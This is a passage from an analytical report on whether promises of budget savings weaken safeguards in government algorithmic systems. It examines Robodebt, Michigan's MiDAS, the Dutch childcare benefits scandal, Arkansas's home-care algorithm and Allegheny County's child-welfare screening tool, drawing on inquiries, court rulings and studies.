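A simple experiment could test whether a savings goal affects spending on safety. Researchers could give several hundred officials the same AI system, budget and information about the system's errors. They would tell half of them to save £3 million and the other half to cut wrong decisions by a third, then let everyone choose how much to spend on testing, reviewers and appeals staff. A third group, told to deliver decisions within six days, would help separate the effect of a savings goal from that of any easily measured goal. The study might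 well understate the effect of a real promised saving, because the officials taking part would have no finance department expecting the money.

### What carries over to AI

The most important factor is whether the organisation itself suffers when something goes wrong. If a benefits agency's AI system crashes, claims pile up and managers hear about it within the hour. Like a reactor shutdown, a crash hurts the organisation, so even a project meant only to save money will probably monitor for it. A wrongful refusal is more like the decline in a nursing home, because it does the organisation little or no harm. A savings project could therefore have excellent monitoring of whether the system is running but almost none of whether its decisions are right.

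The contrast between reactors and nursing homes is weak evidence for this by itself, because the two industries differ in many ways and an explanation is easy to find once the results are known. Caskey and Ozel's comparison is more convincing because it looks at firms under similar earnings pressure and finds a weaker link between that pressure and injuries where injuries cost the firm more. For AI, it suggests that charging an agency for each decision overturned on appeal could protect safety spending even in a savings project, although the charge would not help claimants who never appeal.

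These studies measure ownership, profits, contracting-out or pressure to meet a forecast, not the wording of a budget case. Even the hospitals are an imperfect match, because the government's aim in 1983 was to save money but individual trusts may have had other reasons for outsourcing by 2010. The studies are better evidence about the effect of an enforced promise to save money than about the effect of calling a project "efficient" in an application.

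Most of the studies from other industries also measure harm instead of safety spending. Where they come close to measuring spending, the differences are small. Trusts that outsourced spent about 8% less on cleaning, and nursing assistants' hours fell by 3%. If AI projects justified by savings spent only 3% or 8% less on safety than other projects, the difference would probably go unnoticed, because it is hard to classify projects and add up their safety spending.

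The gap could be much larger in AI. Hospitals have to be cleaned, nursing homes have to meet care standards and airlines have to satisfy federal inspectors, so cost pressure in these industries mostly affects spending above a legal minimum. An AI project with no such minimum can cut its checks entirely. Outsiders can also find the result much harder to discover. English hospitals have to report MRSA infections and an airline cannot easily hide a crash, but a wrongly refused claim may never be recorded as an error unless the claimant appeals.

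## Robodebt: a budget saving and its missing safeguards

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that matched tax records against welfare records to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. It began in 2015 and relied on one method of calculating debts until November 2019, when the government conceded in court that the method was unlawful. The software was far simpler than modern AI and mostly did division. The scheme is still useful evidence, because a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, obtained the emails, drafts and budget papers behind it. They make it possible to trace what a promised saving did to individual safeguards. (All sums below are in Australian dollars.)

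### How averaging produced false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office often knew only what an employer had paid over a financial year. When a recipient didn't supply better evidence, Robodebt's software divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's real income.

A hypothetical student works full-time for half the year without claiming benefits, then studies for the other half on a benefit of $500 a fortnight. In this example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $400 a fortnight.

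| Per fortnight | Working half (13 fortnights) | Studying half (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | $1,600 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $800 | $800 |
| Benefit paid | none | $500 |
| Benefit due, according to the software | none | $300 |
| Supposed overpayment | none | $200 |

The student owes nothing, but the software would report a debt of $2,600, which a 10% penalty would raise to $2,860. If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, the software would have assigned all the income to the half of the year the student worked and found no debt. But employers only had to give the financial year.

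Averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits don't. *Debt by design* (Whiteford, 2021) cites official figures from 2018 showing that 51% of Australia's casual workers had pay that varied between pay periods. Deanna Amato, a former student, brought one of the court cases that ended the method. The welfare agency had claimed just over $3,200 from Amato and taken a tax refund of about $1,700 towards the debt. After Amato sued, officials asked Amato's employers for pay records and cut the debt to $1.48.

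### A saving that needed 866,857 reviews

The government announced the scheme in its May 2015 budget, as part of a package called "Strengthening the Integrity of Welfare Payments". It planned to spend $240 million on the package and expected net savings of $1.7 billion over five years. Most of the savings were to come from income matching, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The scheme was a cost-saving project because its main promised benefit was recovered money, though a researcher who read only the package's title might code it as a service-quality project.

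The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, had already been matching these records for years. Its compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the biggest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details. The new proposal covered 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, which officers would have needed 43 years to review at the old pace. Its promised gross savings were $1.1 billion, or about $1,270 per discrepancy.

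The older process is a useful comparison because it also existed to recover money, yet the same department kept its checks for years. The department dropped them when meeting the budget figure required far more reviews than its officers could do. Other things changed around the same time, including the department's ability to store old data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the budget figure. But it suggests that a specific promised saving did more damage than the general aim of saving money, as the formal model of a fixed saving would predict.

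The budget figure was also unreliable, because officials seem to have assumed that hundreds of thousands of discrepancies meant hundreds of thousands of debts. A discrepancy is not necessarily an overpayment, and officers had already reviewed the files from those years that were most likely to reveal overpayments. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that departments show the finance department the basis for such assumptions so that it could test them.

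### What Cabinet did not learn

Officials did some evaluation before the budget, and the results counted against the proposal. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy and law, advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. That year Human Services also compared averaged debts with manually calculated ones, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The summary does not give the size or direction of the differences, so the figure can't be converted into an amount of money, but it was still a very good reason not to automate the method.

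In a February 2015 briefing, officials told Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, that the proposal would need a change in the law. He agreed that officials should develop it. The version that went to Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee on 25 March did not mention averaging and included an assurance that the way officials assessed income would not change. The committee approved it.

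The Royal Commission connected this omission to the saving. It concluded that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent, knowing that the minister wanted it and that the promised savings depended on averaging. Campbell called the failure to correct it an oversight. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's later investigation of six people, concluded that she had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The Royal Commission also blamed pressure to meet the government's budget expectations for the departments' failure to give Morrison full and frank advice.

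Legal advice and a test on old files cost almost nothing compared with $1.1 billion, so the simple model of safety spending, in which an organisation skips checks to save money, does not explain Robodebt well. What these checks had found threatened the budget saving, because a lawful and accurate version of the scheme would have raised far less. A savings project may therefore neglect even free evaluation if the results could undermine its budget case.

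### A pilot that nobody evaluated

Human Services ran a pilot with 2,600 recipients in May and June 2015. About 60% did not respond when the department tried to contact them, a much higher proportion than assumed in the budget. Officials drafted a brief on the results for Campbell but did not send it. The department launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilot or the manual version that followed it. It had not yet tested the screens with users, which it planned to do in 2017.

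Some of the system's early faults were less closely linked to the saving. The Royal Commission attributed them to haste rather than a deliberate choice. The haste was still connected to the budget, because the Cabinet proposal included a start date of 1 July 2015 and officials concentrated on meeting it.

The scheme also gave the department little financial reason to worry about the 60%. When a letter went to an old address and nobody replied, the software averaged the person's income and could raise a debt. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. If the budget case had promised more accurate payments, officials would have had to treat the unanswered letters as missing data.

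### Checks moved from the department to recipients

Human review, which falls under monitoring, is the safeguard most clearly linked to the saving. An officer used to investigate each selected discrepancy before anyone raised a debt, but under Robodebt the department aimed to process most cases entirely online, with as little staff involvement as possible. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* describes this change as "critical to achieving the predicted savings".

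Staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that recipients would have to respond online. The Royal Commission called minimal contact with staff "vital to the anticipated savings", but a phone call would have been the easiest way for a confused recipient to seek redress.

Before Robodebt, the department gathered evidence that a debt existed. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Whiteford argues that shifting this work onto the public was a significant part of the original cost saving. In the terms used for the invented benefits agency, the department had stopped paying for reviewers who were still necessary.

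Human Services lost some of the saving because the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of short-term and agency staff to deal with enquiries. In 2017 the minister also restored a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging. A survey that covered only whether a human reviewed the decisions would have recorded this as an improvement, but the debts were still unlawful, and the department still used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of debt calculations in the three financial years from 2017–18.

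### Appeals that changed nothing

Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, but the debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt, so it was very hard to know what to challenge. Some people appealed successfully, and several tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but kept using the method. It did not appeal an important ruling in March 2017, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not easily learn of them.

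The promised saving explains less of officials' later conduct. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Royal Commission attributed much of it to fear of exposure. Officials withheld legal advice from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, and the Ombudsman's April 2017 report then helped ministers defend the scheme. Still, the Royal Commission thought officials saw stopping as impossible because of the focus on savings and on fulfilling earlier promises.

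Human Services also paid the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers for a report on the scheme's problems but never received the final version. In 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz, paid by Social Services for legal advice, advised that averaging was not permissible, and the department left the advice in draft. Both payments would count as safety spending in a budget audit, although neither protected anyone. This is a serious weakness in using spending to measure safety, at least for organisations that do not want to know about problems.

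Whiteford reports the Ombudsman's finding that Human Services had not modelled how much money Robodebt would wrongly recover. In theory, a project justified by budget savings would be likely to skip this modelling, because every false debt that someone paid added to the saving.

### The final bill

Later budgets extended the scheme to more years and promised more money. The Royal Commission's accounts, as the Attorney-General's Department summarises them, cover 2014–15 to 2021–22.

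| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Savings promised in budgets | 4,772 |
| Savings delivered | 406 |
| Cost of setting up, running and winding back the scheme | 971 |
| Net cost | 565 |

Robodebt delivered less than 9% of the promised saving and cost more than twice what it saved. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme also examined the cost of the inquiries, including its own.

The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people, and the Royal Commission put the debts written off at $1.751 billion. The second figure probably includes the first, so adding them would count the refunds twice. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021), the judgment approving the first class action settlement, the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion and collected about $751 million of it.

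That first settlement paid recipients about $112 million. Lawyers appealed in 2024, and SBS notes that the original settlement had not considered what the Royal Commission later uncovered. The government agreed to a new settlement in September 2025, and the Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, it provides another $475 million in compensation, $13.5 million for legal costs and up to $60 million for administration. Compensation alone now exceeds the scheme's total savings. Adding the new settlement to the Royal Commission's figure for the scheme's net cost gives roughly $1.1 billion.

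The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) gives a much larger figure, a cost to the government of more than $2.4 billion. This is almost exactly the sum of the two settlements and the $1.751 billion in cancelled debts. If it was calculated this way, it counts as a loss a great deal of money that the government was never owed.

None of these totals includes the time recipients spent looking for payslips, or their distress. Two mothers gave evidence to the Royal Commission about sons who had died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme.

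The bill may not make the next department more careful, because it came so late. Recipients received the first compensation in 2022, seven years after the budget, and the lawyers running the new settlement expect to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028. An official who had to find savings for the 2015 budget could ignore nearly all of the bill and still meet every target.

### Budget rules or bad conduct

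Jacob Priergaard, a researcher at the Australian National University, thinks the budget system produced Robodebt. *Not my debt* traces the scheme to the rules for making federal budgets, the split between the department that made welfare policy and the one that delivered it, and Human Services' own arrangements for fraud and compliance. Officials had been adding compliance measures on top of earlier ones for about 30 years, and Robodebt was the next addition.

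The Australian National University's *How rebuilt institutions can prevent another Robodebt* describes the budget pressure behind the scheme. Agencies had to find savings each year and offset any new spending. A department that only delivered services couldn't redesign benefits to save money, so it could either become more efficient or enforce the existing rules more strictly. Officials saw data-matching as the least harmful way to do this. Until Robodebt, though, people had made the decisions.

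Whiteford's budget history supports this account. Most of the extra spending in these savings packages went to Human Services, for computers and staff. The same 2015 budget began a costly replacement of the welfare payment system and required the portfolio to cover the cost from existing resources. Whiteford suggests that Robodebt may have helped pay for the replacement. If so, the department had two financial reasons to propose the scheme, and neither depended on the debts being real.

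Based on this diagnosis, Priergaard proposes changing the budget process and restructuring the portfolio to bring policy and delivery closer together. The Royal Commission went partway, recommending a review of the portfolio's structure. Its six recommendations on budget proposals cover legal advice and the documentation of assumptions, but not the offset requirement or funding for evaluation, monitoring or redress. A department could follow all six and still promise a saving that left no money for reviewers, provided the plan was lawful and its assumptions were documented.

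One objection is that these budget rules applied for decades without producing another Robodebt, so something else must have happened in 2015. There is good evidence that officials misled others. In Operation Myrtleford, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials while they prepared the Cabinet submission. It made a similar finding against Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, for misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, including Morrison and Campbell.

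The investigators were deciding whether six individuals had been corrupt, not whether the scheme was sound, so clearing four of them does not mean that Cabinet received proper information. They did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because key admissions made to the investigation would be inadmissible in a criminal court. They made no new recommendations, on the grounds that the government had already implemented the Royal Commission's changes to the budget process and to agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman. Those changes may well prevent another misleading submission, but the investigation did not try to settle Priergaard's worry about the demand for savings that made such a submission useful.

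Whiteford's own explanation gives more weight to unlawfulness and politics. The government tried to get a result that the law did not allow and carried on after warnings in 2017, which Whiteford considers possible "policy malfeasance". Many politicians and voters saw welfare recipients as undeserving and a burden on taxpayers. The Royal Commission reached a similar view of ministers' attitudes and found that welfare fraud was minuscule.

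Hostility helps to explain why the scheme survived 2017. By then the department had seen widespread news coverage of false debts, and it gradually became clear that the savings would never arrive. If money had been the only motive, the government would have had good reason to stop. But in late 2016 it had announced a further $3.7 billion in net savings as part of its plan for a balanced budget. It could postpone the embarrassment of a visible gap in that plan by continuing the scheme.

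The explanations are more compatible than their supporters sometimes suggest. Budget pressure made the proposal attractive, misleading paperwork got it past the lawyers, and contempt for recipients made their complaints easy to dismiss. But to predict safety spending, we need to know which of these was essential. If budget pressure is enough on its own, auditors should expect weak safeguards in many projects justified by savings. If the scheme also needed officials willing to mislead their colleagues, a savings justification is a much weaker warning sign.

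### What one case can support

Robodebt is strong evidence that a promised saving *can* lead to the removal of safeguards. Nobody could have reviewed 866,857 files by hand on the budget's timetable with anything close to the old staffing. The Royal Commission wrote its account after the disaster, when it was natural to blame the savings target for every bad decision, but this calculation doesn't depend on hindsight.

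Robodebt and the similar scandals in Michigan and the Netherlands provide almost no evidence of how often cost-saving projects neglect safeguards. Robodebt was also an extreme case, because its method was wrong for anyone with uneven earnings and officials had evidence of this before they started. An ordinary savings project might cut its testing budget by a tenth and never attract an inquiry.

The same archive may contain better evidence on frequency. The package that contained Robodebt was one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio for the 2015–16 budget. A researcher with access to all 51 could sort them by whether they promised savings, then compare how much each proposal allocated to evaluation, monitoring and redress. Because the proposals came from one portfolio in one year, under the same budget rules, this comparison would rule out several rival explanations. If most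 of the savings proposals kept their checks, Robodebt would look like the work of particular people, but if many of them had also quietly dropped checks, Priergaard's account would be much harder to dismiss.

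## Other failed public algorithms tied to savings

Critics often cite public algorithms in Michigan, the Netherlands and Arkansas, along with Robodebt, as examples of governments automating to save money. That description fits Michigan's unemployment fraud system fairly well, but the Dutch childcare benefits algorithm only in part. Arkansas officials, however, defended their home-care algorithm as more objective than nurses' judgement.

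### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013 to replace a 30-year-old mainframe. Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017) lists its official goals, including better customer service, more accurate data and lower operating costs. SAS, the software company that supplied the fraud-detection part, announced a narrower aim for it, to "fight fraud, waste and abuse". A researcher might therefore code the whole project as service-quality but its most harmful part as cost-saving.

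In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) put the main MiDAS contract at more than $47 million, with another $14 million for SAS and $18 million for a company to manage the project. Project management wouldn't show whether the system's fraud findings were right. They found no sign that the agency tested MiDAS before launch, and the agency never did an impact assessment.

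The state designed MiDAS to work without human intervention, according to a state report cited in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The agency later acknowledged that most fraud cases between 2013 and 2015 had no human review at any stage. It also listed reduced staff time among the system's benefits.

Redress was just as limited. MiDAS sent its warnings to the claimant's account on the unemployment system instead of a personal email address, so people who had found work and stopped claiming could easily miss them. Anyone who didn't reply within ten days got an automatic demand for money. After a 30-day appeal period, the state could take the person's wages and tax refunds. Michigan Building Trades reports that auditors found the agency left 89% of calls unanswered in two separate test weeks. Redden and colleagues put the figure at 96%. By April 2015,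 more than 26,000 appeals were waiting for a judge.

Many of the false findings came from averaging, the same mistake as in Robodebt. MiDAS spread quarterly wage data evenly across the weeks, so a claimant's truthful report of a week without work could look like a lie. There may also have been a problem in moving records from the old mainframe, which Government Technology reported that officials would neither confirm nor deny.

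Robodebt treated a mismatch as a debt, whereas MiDAS treated it as fraud. Michigan's fraud penalty was four times the sum in question, on top of repayment, and no other state charged more than one and a half times the sum. A false debt of $2,600 would have grown to $2,860 with Robodebt's 10% penalty and to $13,000 with Michigan's.

The penalties went into a fund that had mostly paid for the agency's own activities, and in 2015 legislators allowed the state to spend the money on other things. The fund held $3.1 million in 2011 and $68.8 million by September 2014. Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M* cites a legislative estimate that it later reached $102.5 million. Some of that growth may have come before MiDAS, which launched in 2013. Even so, an unchallenged false finding could bring in five dollars for every dollar the agency had supposedly overpaid. In the formal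 model's terms, the agency's weight on this kind of harm was well below zero. But there is no sign that anyone had promised the penalty money in a budget, so MiDAS is better evidence about an incentive than about a promised saving.

### How often MiDAS was wrong

Claimants, their lawyers and journalists exposed the problem. Community groups wrote to the US Department of Labor, and lawyers filed a federal lawsuit in April 2015. The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings that September. The state auditor's two main reports came out in 2016, after the automation had stopped. In the second, the auditor found that poor notices had kept accused people from appealing in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

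People quote several error rates for MiDAS, and they measure different things.

| Who checked | Which cases | Share not upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Judges, as counted by the state auditor | Fraud findings that claimants appealed | 92% |
| The agency, in its first review | Findings made by the computer | 93% |
| The agency, in early 2017 | Part of a further group of about 28,000 | 47.5% |

The judges' figure is the weakest evidence, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The agency also lost most appeals that had nothing to do with fraud, with judges siding with it in only 21% of them. The 93% figure is much more damaging because it comes from the agency's own review and doesn't depend on who appealed.

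The last figure comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). These cases had involved MiDAS to some extent, presumably alongside staff. If so, the error rate was about half as high where people took part. That fits the idea that human review prevents harm, although staff may have handled easier cases. Reversing nearly half of the findings is still a terrible result. If the remaining findings were reversed at the same rate, about 13,000 in this group were wrong. Adding them to the 20,000 or more people falsely accused by the computer gives at least 33,000, not far from the 40,000 that Redden and colleagues report.

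The agency agreed to refund $20.8 million. In January 2024, more than ten years after the launch, a court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,200 people, according to Bridge Michigan. That is roughly $6,250 each before legal fees. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, notes that the settlement will refund more than the agency had falsely claimed from them. By then, some people had already gone bankrupt or lost their homes.

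Refunds and the settlement total $40.8 million, less than half of what the penalty fund held at its reported peak. That total leaves out the state's legal costs, and some of the penalties were surely deserved. But Michigan may well have come out ahead financially, whereas Robodebt cost Australia more than twice what it saved, so a finance department can't assume that careless automation will always lose money.

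### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and reclaims it if they turn out not to qualify. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The model's official purpose was to prevent errors and fraud. Ministers expected the extra anti-fraud work to pay for itself, so recovered money was a large part of the promised benefit. Amnesty International argued in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that this expectation encouraged the authority to reclaim as much as possible, whether or not its accusations were true.

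Unlike MiDAS, the Dutch system included human review, but the review was poor. Officials received no explanation of why the model had given an application a high score, so they had little basis for disagreeing with it. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

The recovery rule did more damage than the model. If parents made a small mistake, such as failing to prove they had paid their full share of childcare costs, officials could reclaim the whole year's benefit. For example, if a family received €12,000 but could prove it had paid only €900 of its €1,000 share, the authority could demand the full €12,000. Under a proportionate rule, it would have repaid a modest sum. Appeals were of little use because the country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

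Parents, a lawyer, journalists and a few members of parliament uncovered the scandal over several years. In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee concluded that officials had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and also blamed ministers, parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021. A second parliamentary inquiry, which reported in 2024, examined anti-fraud policy more broadly and was similarly harsh about all three branches of the state.

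The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, before assessing their actual losses. Tens of thousands of parents have qualified, and the total cost runs to billions of euros. The anti-fraud work is very unlikely to have paid for itself.

### Arkansas's home-care hours

Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for carers in Arkansas who help disabled people with tasks such as dressing and bathing. For about 17 years, nurses assessed each person and used their own judgement to set the weekly hours of care, commonly up to 56, according to Midpage (2017), a legal research service. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services switched to an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, in a programme that served about 8,800 people, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018). The algorithm sorted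 people into groups based on their assessment answers. Everyone in a group got the same hours, and nurses could no longer adjust them.

Officials had a respectable case for this, because two nurses might give different hours to people with the same needs, and a formula would not. The federal agency in charge of Medicaid agreed, telling the state that it "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. Treating people more consistently is a service-quality justification. Cutting hours also saves money, and many people's hours fell, but that doesn't prove that anyone had promised savings. The justification is best treated as mixed.

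People who sued the department said the algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. A cut of that size would reduce 56 hours a week to about 32.

The department also removed the simplest way to catch a bad result when it took away nurses' discretion. A nurse could notice that one patient had a strong spouse at home while another with the same test answers lived alone. Nurses could not adjust the fixed hours for anything the questions had missed.

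The software also contained mistakes, as Colin Lecher reported for The Verge in *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018). The version in use didn't account properly for diabetes, and a separate error in how it handled cerebral palsy gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. The lawsuit exposed both errors. The department might have found them earlier, at little cost, by comparing the algorithm's results for people with these two conditions against its years of nurses' decisions.

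Seven people sued in January 2017, and in February a judge stopped the department from cutting their hours. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order later that year. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the judge ruled in May 2018 that the department had not given the public adequate notice, because its announcement of the new rules did not explain the nature and significance of the change. The judge barred the department from using the algorithm until it adopted the rules properly.

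The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that legislators approved an emergency rule that same week, and the department kept using the algorithm. The judge held the department in contempt of court for "willful defiance". The state Supreme Court overturned that decision five to two, according to the newspaper.

The plaintiffs had asked the court to rule on whether the new system was valid, so their case didn't produce a compensation bill like Michigan's. Most of the known harm fell on disabled people who had to manage with less help, and it doesn't appear in any budget. The ruling on notice also gave the department little reason to improve the algorithm, because the department could comply by describing the method properly and then keep every cut.

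### Sixty-one cancelled systems

Redden and colleagues looked for automated systems that governments had paused or cancelled, by asking experts for examples and searching news reports and government documents. By September 2020 they had found 61, from Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Their list includes MiDAS and Robodebt but is clearly incomplete, because it omits the Dutch childcare model and the Arkansas algorithm.

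Most of the systems were cancelled for more than one reason. Agencies' doubts about whether the system worked contributed to 31 cancellations, criticism from civil society groups to 26, critical media investigations to 24 and legal action to 19. Officials' concerns about privacy or bias contributed to only 13.

Eighteen of the 61 entries are pre-emptive bans, many of them on facial recognition. Of the other 43 systems, governments stopped three during development, nine after a pilot and 31 (72%) only after they had gone into use and were already affecting people.

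The study has no separate record of why each government wanted its system, so it can't show directly whether savings projects failed differently, though some of its summaries mention the original purpose. Canada expected its Phoenix payroll system to save C$70 million a year. Instead, the system left about 150,000 government employees with late or incorrect pay and cost C$2.2 billion, equal to more than 31 years of the promised savings. A Senate committee was dismayed that the project went ahead with minimal independent oversight.

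Indiana's $1.3 billion contract to automate welfare applications required faster decisions. IBM's system and call-centre staff met that requirement by denying benefits to thousands of people. Speed can count as better service, so this is an example of the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts when a service goal is easy to measure.

Several British councils fit the pattern less neatly. They bought software that rated benefit claims by risk so that staff could spend less time checking the low-risk ones. Bristol dropped it after finding that it had not reduced staff workload as expected and had identified very few fraudulent claims. North Tyneside dropped it because it often rated low-risk claims as high-risk without giving a reason, which delayed payments. Both councils monitored these savings projects, but Bristol was mainly checking whether it had achieved the savings, and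 the errors in North Tyneside probably created extra work for the council's own staff. We can infer little from either decision about whether the council would have noticed an error that only hurt claimants.

Redden and colleagues also examined 12 cases in detail, four in each of three areas. Their descriptions make it possible to compare when governments stopped the systems in each area, which Redden and colleagues did not do.

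| Area | Stopped before or during a trial | Stopped after going live |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | None | Robodebt, MiDAS, SyRI (Netherlands), British councils' risk ratings |
| Child welfare | Gladsaxe (Denmark), New Zealand, Hackney (London) | Illinois |
| Policing | Baden-Württemberg (Germany), New Zealand | Los Angeles, Durham (England) |

Fraud detection is mostly meant to save money, while child protection is meant to improve service quality. All four fraud systems went live, compared with one of the four child-welfare systems. We would expect this if savings projects get less evaluation before launch. If the purpose made no difference, a split this lopsided in the same direction would happen by chance about one time in 14. The cases are also not a random sample, because the researchers chose them for being easy to compare across countries.

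An early stop doesn't always mean that evaluation worked, either. Denmark shelved the Gladsaxe model after public criticism and a data leak. Hackney's "pilot" lasted about four years and assessed real families. People may protest sooner about a system that scores children than about one that looks for benefit fraud. If so, the table would reflect public sympathy more than safety spending.

Los Angeles County evaluated its model better. In 2014 it used old reports instead of live cases to test a model meant to identify children at risk of a tragic outcome. The model had a false positive rate of 95%, and the county dropped it. That figure isn't directly comparable to MiDAS's 93%, but the county learned about its model's errors without wrongly investigating any families.

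A researcher could extend this comparison to the 43 systems on the list that were more than pre-emptive bans. They would need to find each system's original budget case, classify its main promise and check whether the government stopped it before or after it went live. This could show whether agencies find problems later when the main promise is to save money, but not which kind of project fails more often, because every system on the list failed.

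### Savings, weak law or distrust

In Michigan, the agency's interest in money is hard to separate from its distrust of claimants. The penalties gave it a reason not to look for false findings of fraud, but officials also chose to treat an unanswered notice as fraud when they could have treated it as an ordinary overpayment. An agency interested only in money should have pursued employers who owed it money as hard as it pursued claimants, but an audit found that it had still not fully complied with calls to take more of those employers to court (Associated Press, 2017). This is some evidence of distrust, though suing an employer costs far more than automatically seizing a tax refund.

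Some of MiDAS's problems look more like general neglect. The agency lost most of its non-fraud appeals and paid $65,000 in benefits to people in prison, an error that cost it money. Weak law explains less, because the rules existed but the federal government was slow to enforce them. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, wrote that the automated process had broken federal law, and federal oversight eventually forced the agency to put an employee back in charge of verifying fraud findings. Savings, including the money from penalties, are probably the best single explanation for why MiDAS had so few safeguards, but the case would be stronger with a budget document that promised them.

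The law was the most important factor in the Dutch scandal. With the same model and the same pressure to recover money, a proportionate recovery rule would have left many families with small debts instead of ruinous ones. Distrust helps to explain why officials counted foreign nationality as a risk and read minor mistakes as signs of fraud. The expectation that enforcement would pay for itself made both problems worse, but it could not have produced such large debts without the disproportionate rule. Dutch courts were able to stop some fraud systems. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a separate system for detecting welfare and tax fraud, because it did not fairly balance fraud detection against people's privacy.

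Savings are the weakest explanation for what happened in Arkansas. Distrust there was mainly directed at nurses, whose judgement federal officials considered too subjective. Weak law best explains why the cuts lasted, because in 2018 the court ruled on whether the department had announced the algorithm properly, not on whether disabled people were getting enough care. An auditor who flagged only projects justified by savings might have missed this one.

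## Projects justified by better service

Four well-known projects that promised better service provide mixed evidence on whether agencies take more care with such projects, which the failures in Michigan, the Netherlands and Arkansas can't show. A Pennsylvania county and the city of Amsterdam tested their algorithms thoroughly. But many US hospitals adopted a sepsis warning tool that performed poorly when outside researchers tested it, and England's exam regulator gave students almost no way to challenge the grades its algorithm produced in 2020.

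### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Since August 2016, staff in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The tool uses county records to predict the risk that a court will remove a child from home within two years. Staff usually see a score from 1 to 20 and make their own decision. If the score is above 17 and a child aged 16 or under is involved, the default is to investigate, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to.

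The county's official purpose was to improve the quality and consistency of these decisions, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). Staff could already look up a family's records, but they had little guidance on how to use them, and the county couldn't tell whether they had looked. Erin Dalton, the department's director, argued that workers shouldn't have to make some 15,000 such decisions a year with very imperfect information, according to NCJA, a US criminal justice association. Neither account mentions a promised saving, though a tool that helps staff sort that many reports might also save time.

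The county commissioned and published an ethics review by two academics, Dare and Gambrill (2017). They concluded in *Ethical Analysis* that because the tool was more accurate than existing decisions, not using it would raise ethical problems. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2017) agreed. NCCPR (2022), a group that campaigns against needless removals of children, objects that one reviewer was a faculty colleague of one of the tool's creators.

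The launch documents, *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Vaithianathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2017), also included a promise to publish evaluations of the tool's effects. The county hired Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince to do an independent evaluation, published in 2019. They found that staff had become better at identifying children who needed help, but found no evidence that decisions had become more consistent, which was half of the official purpose.

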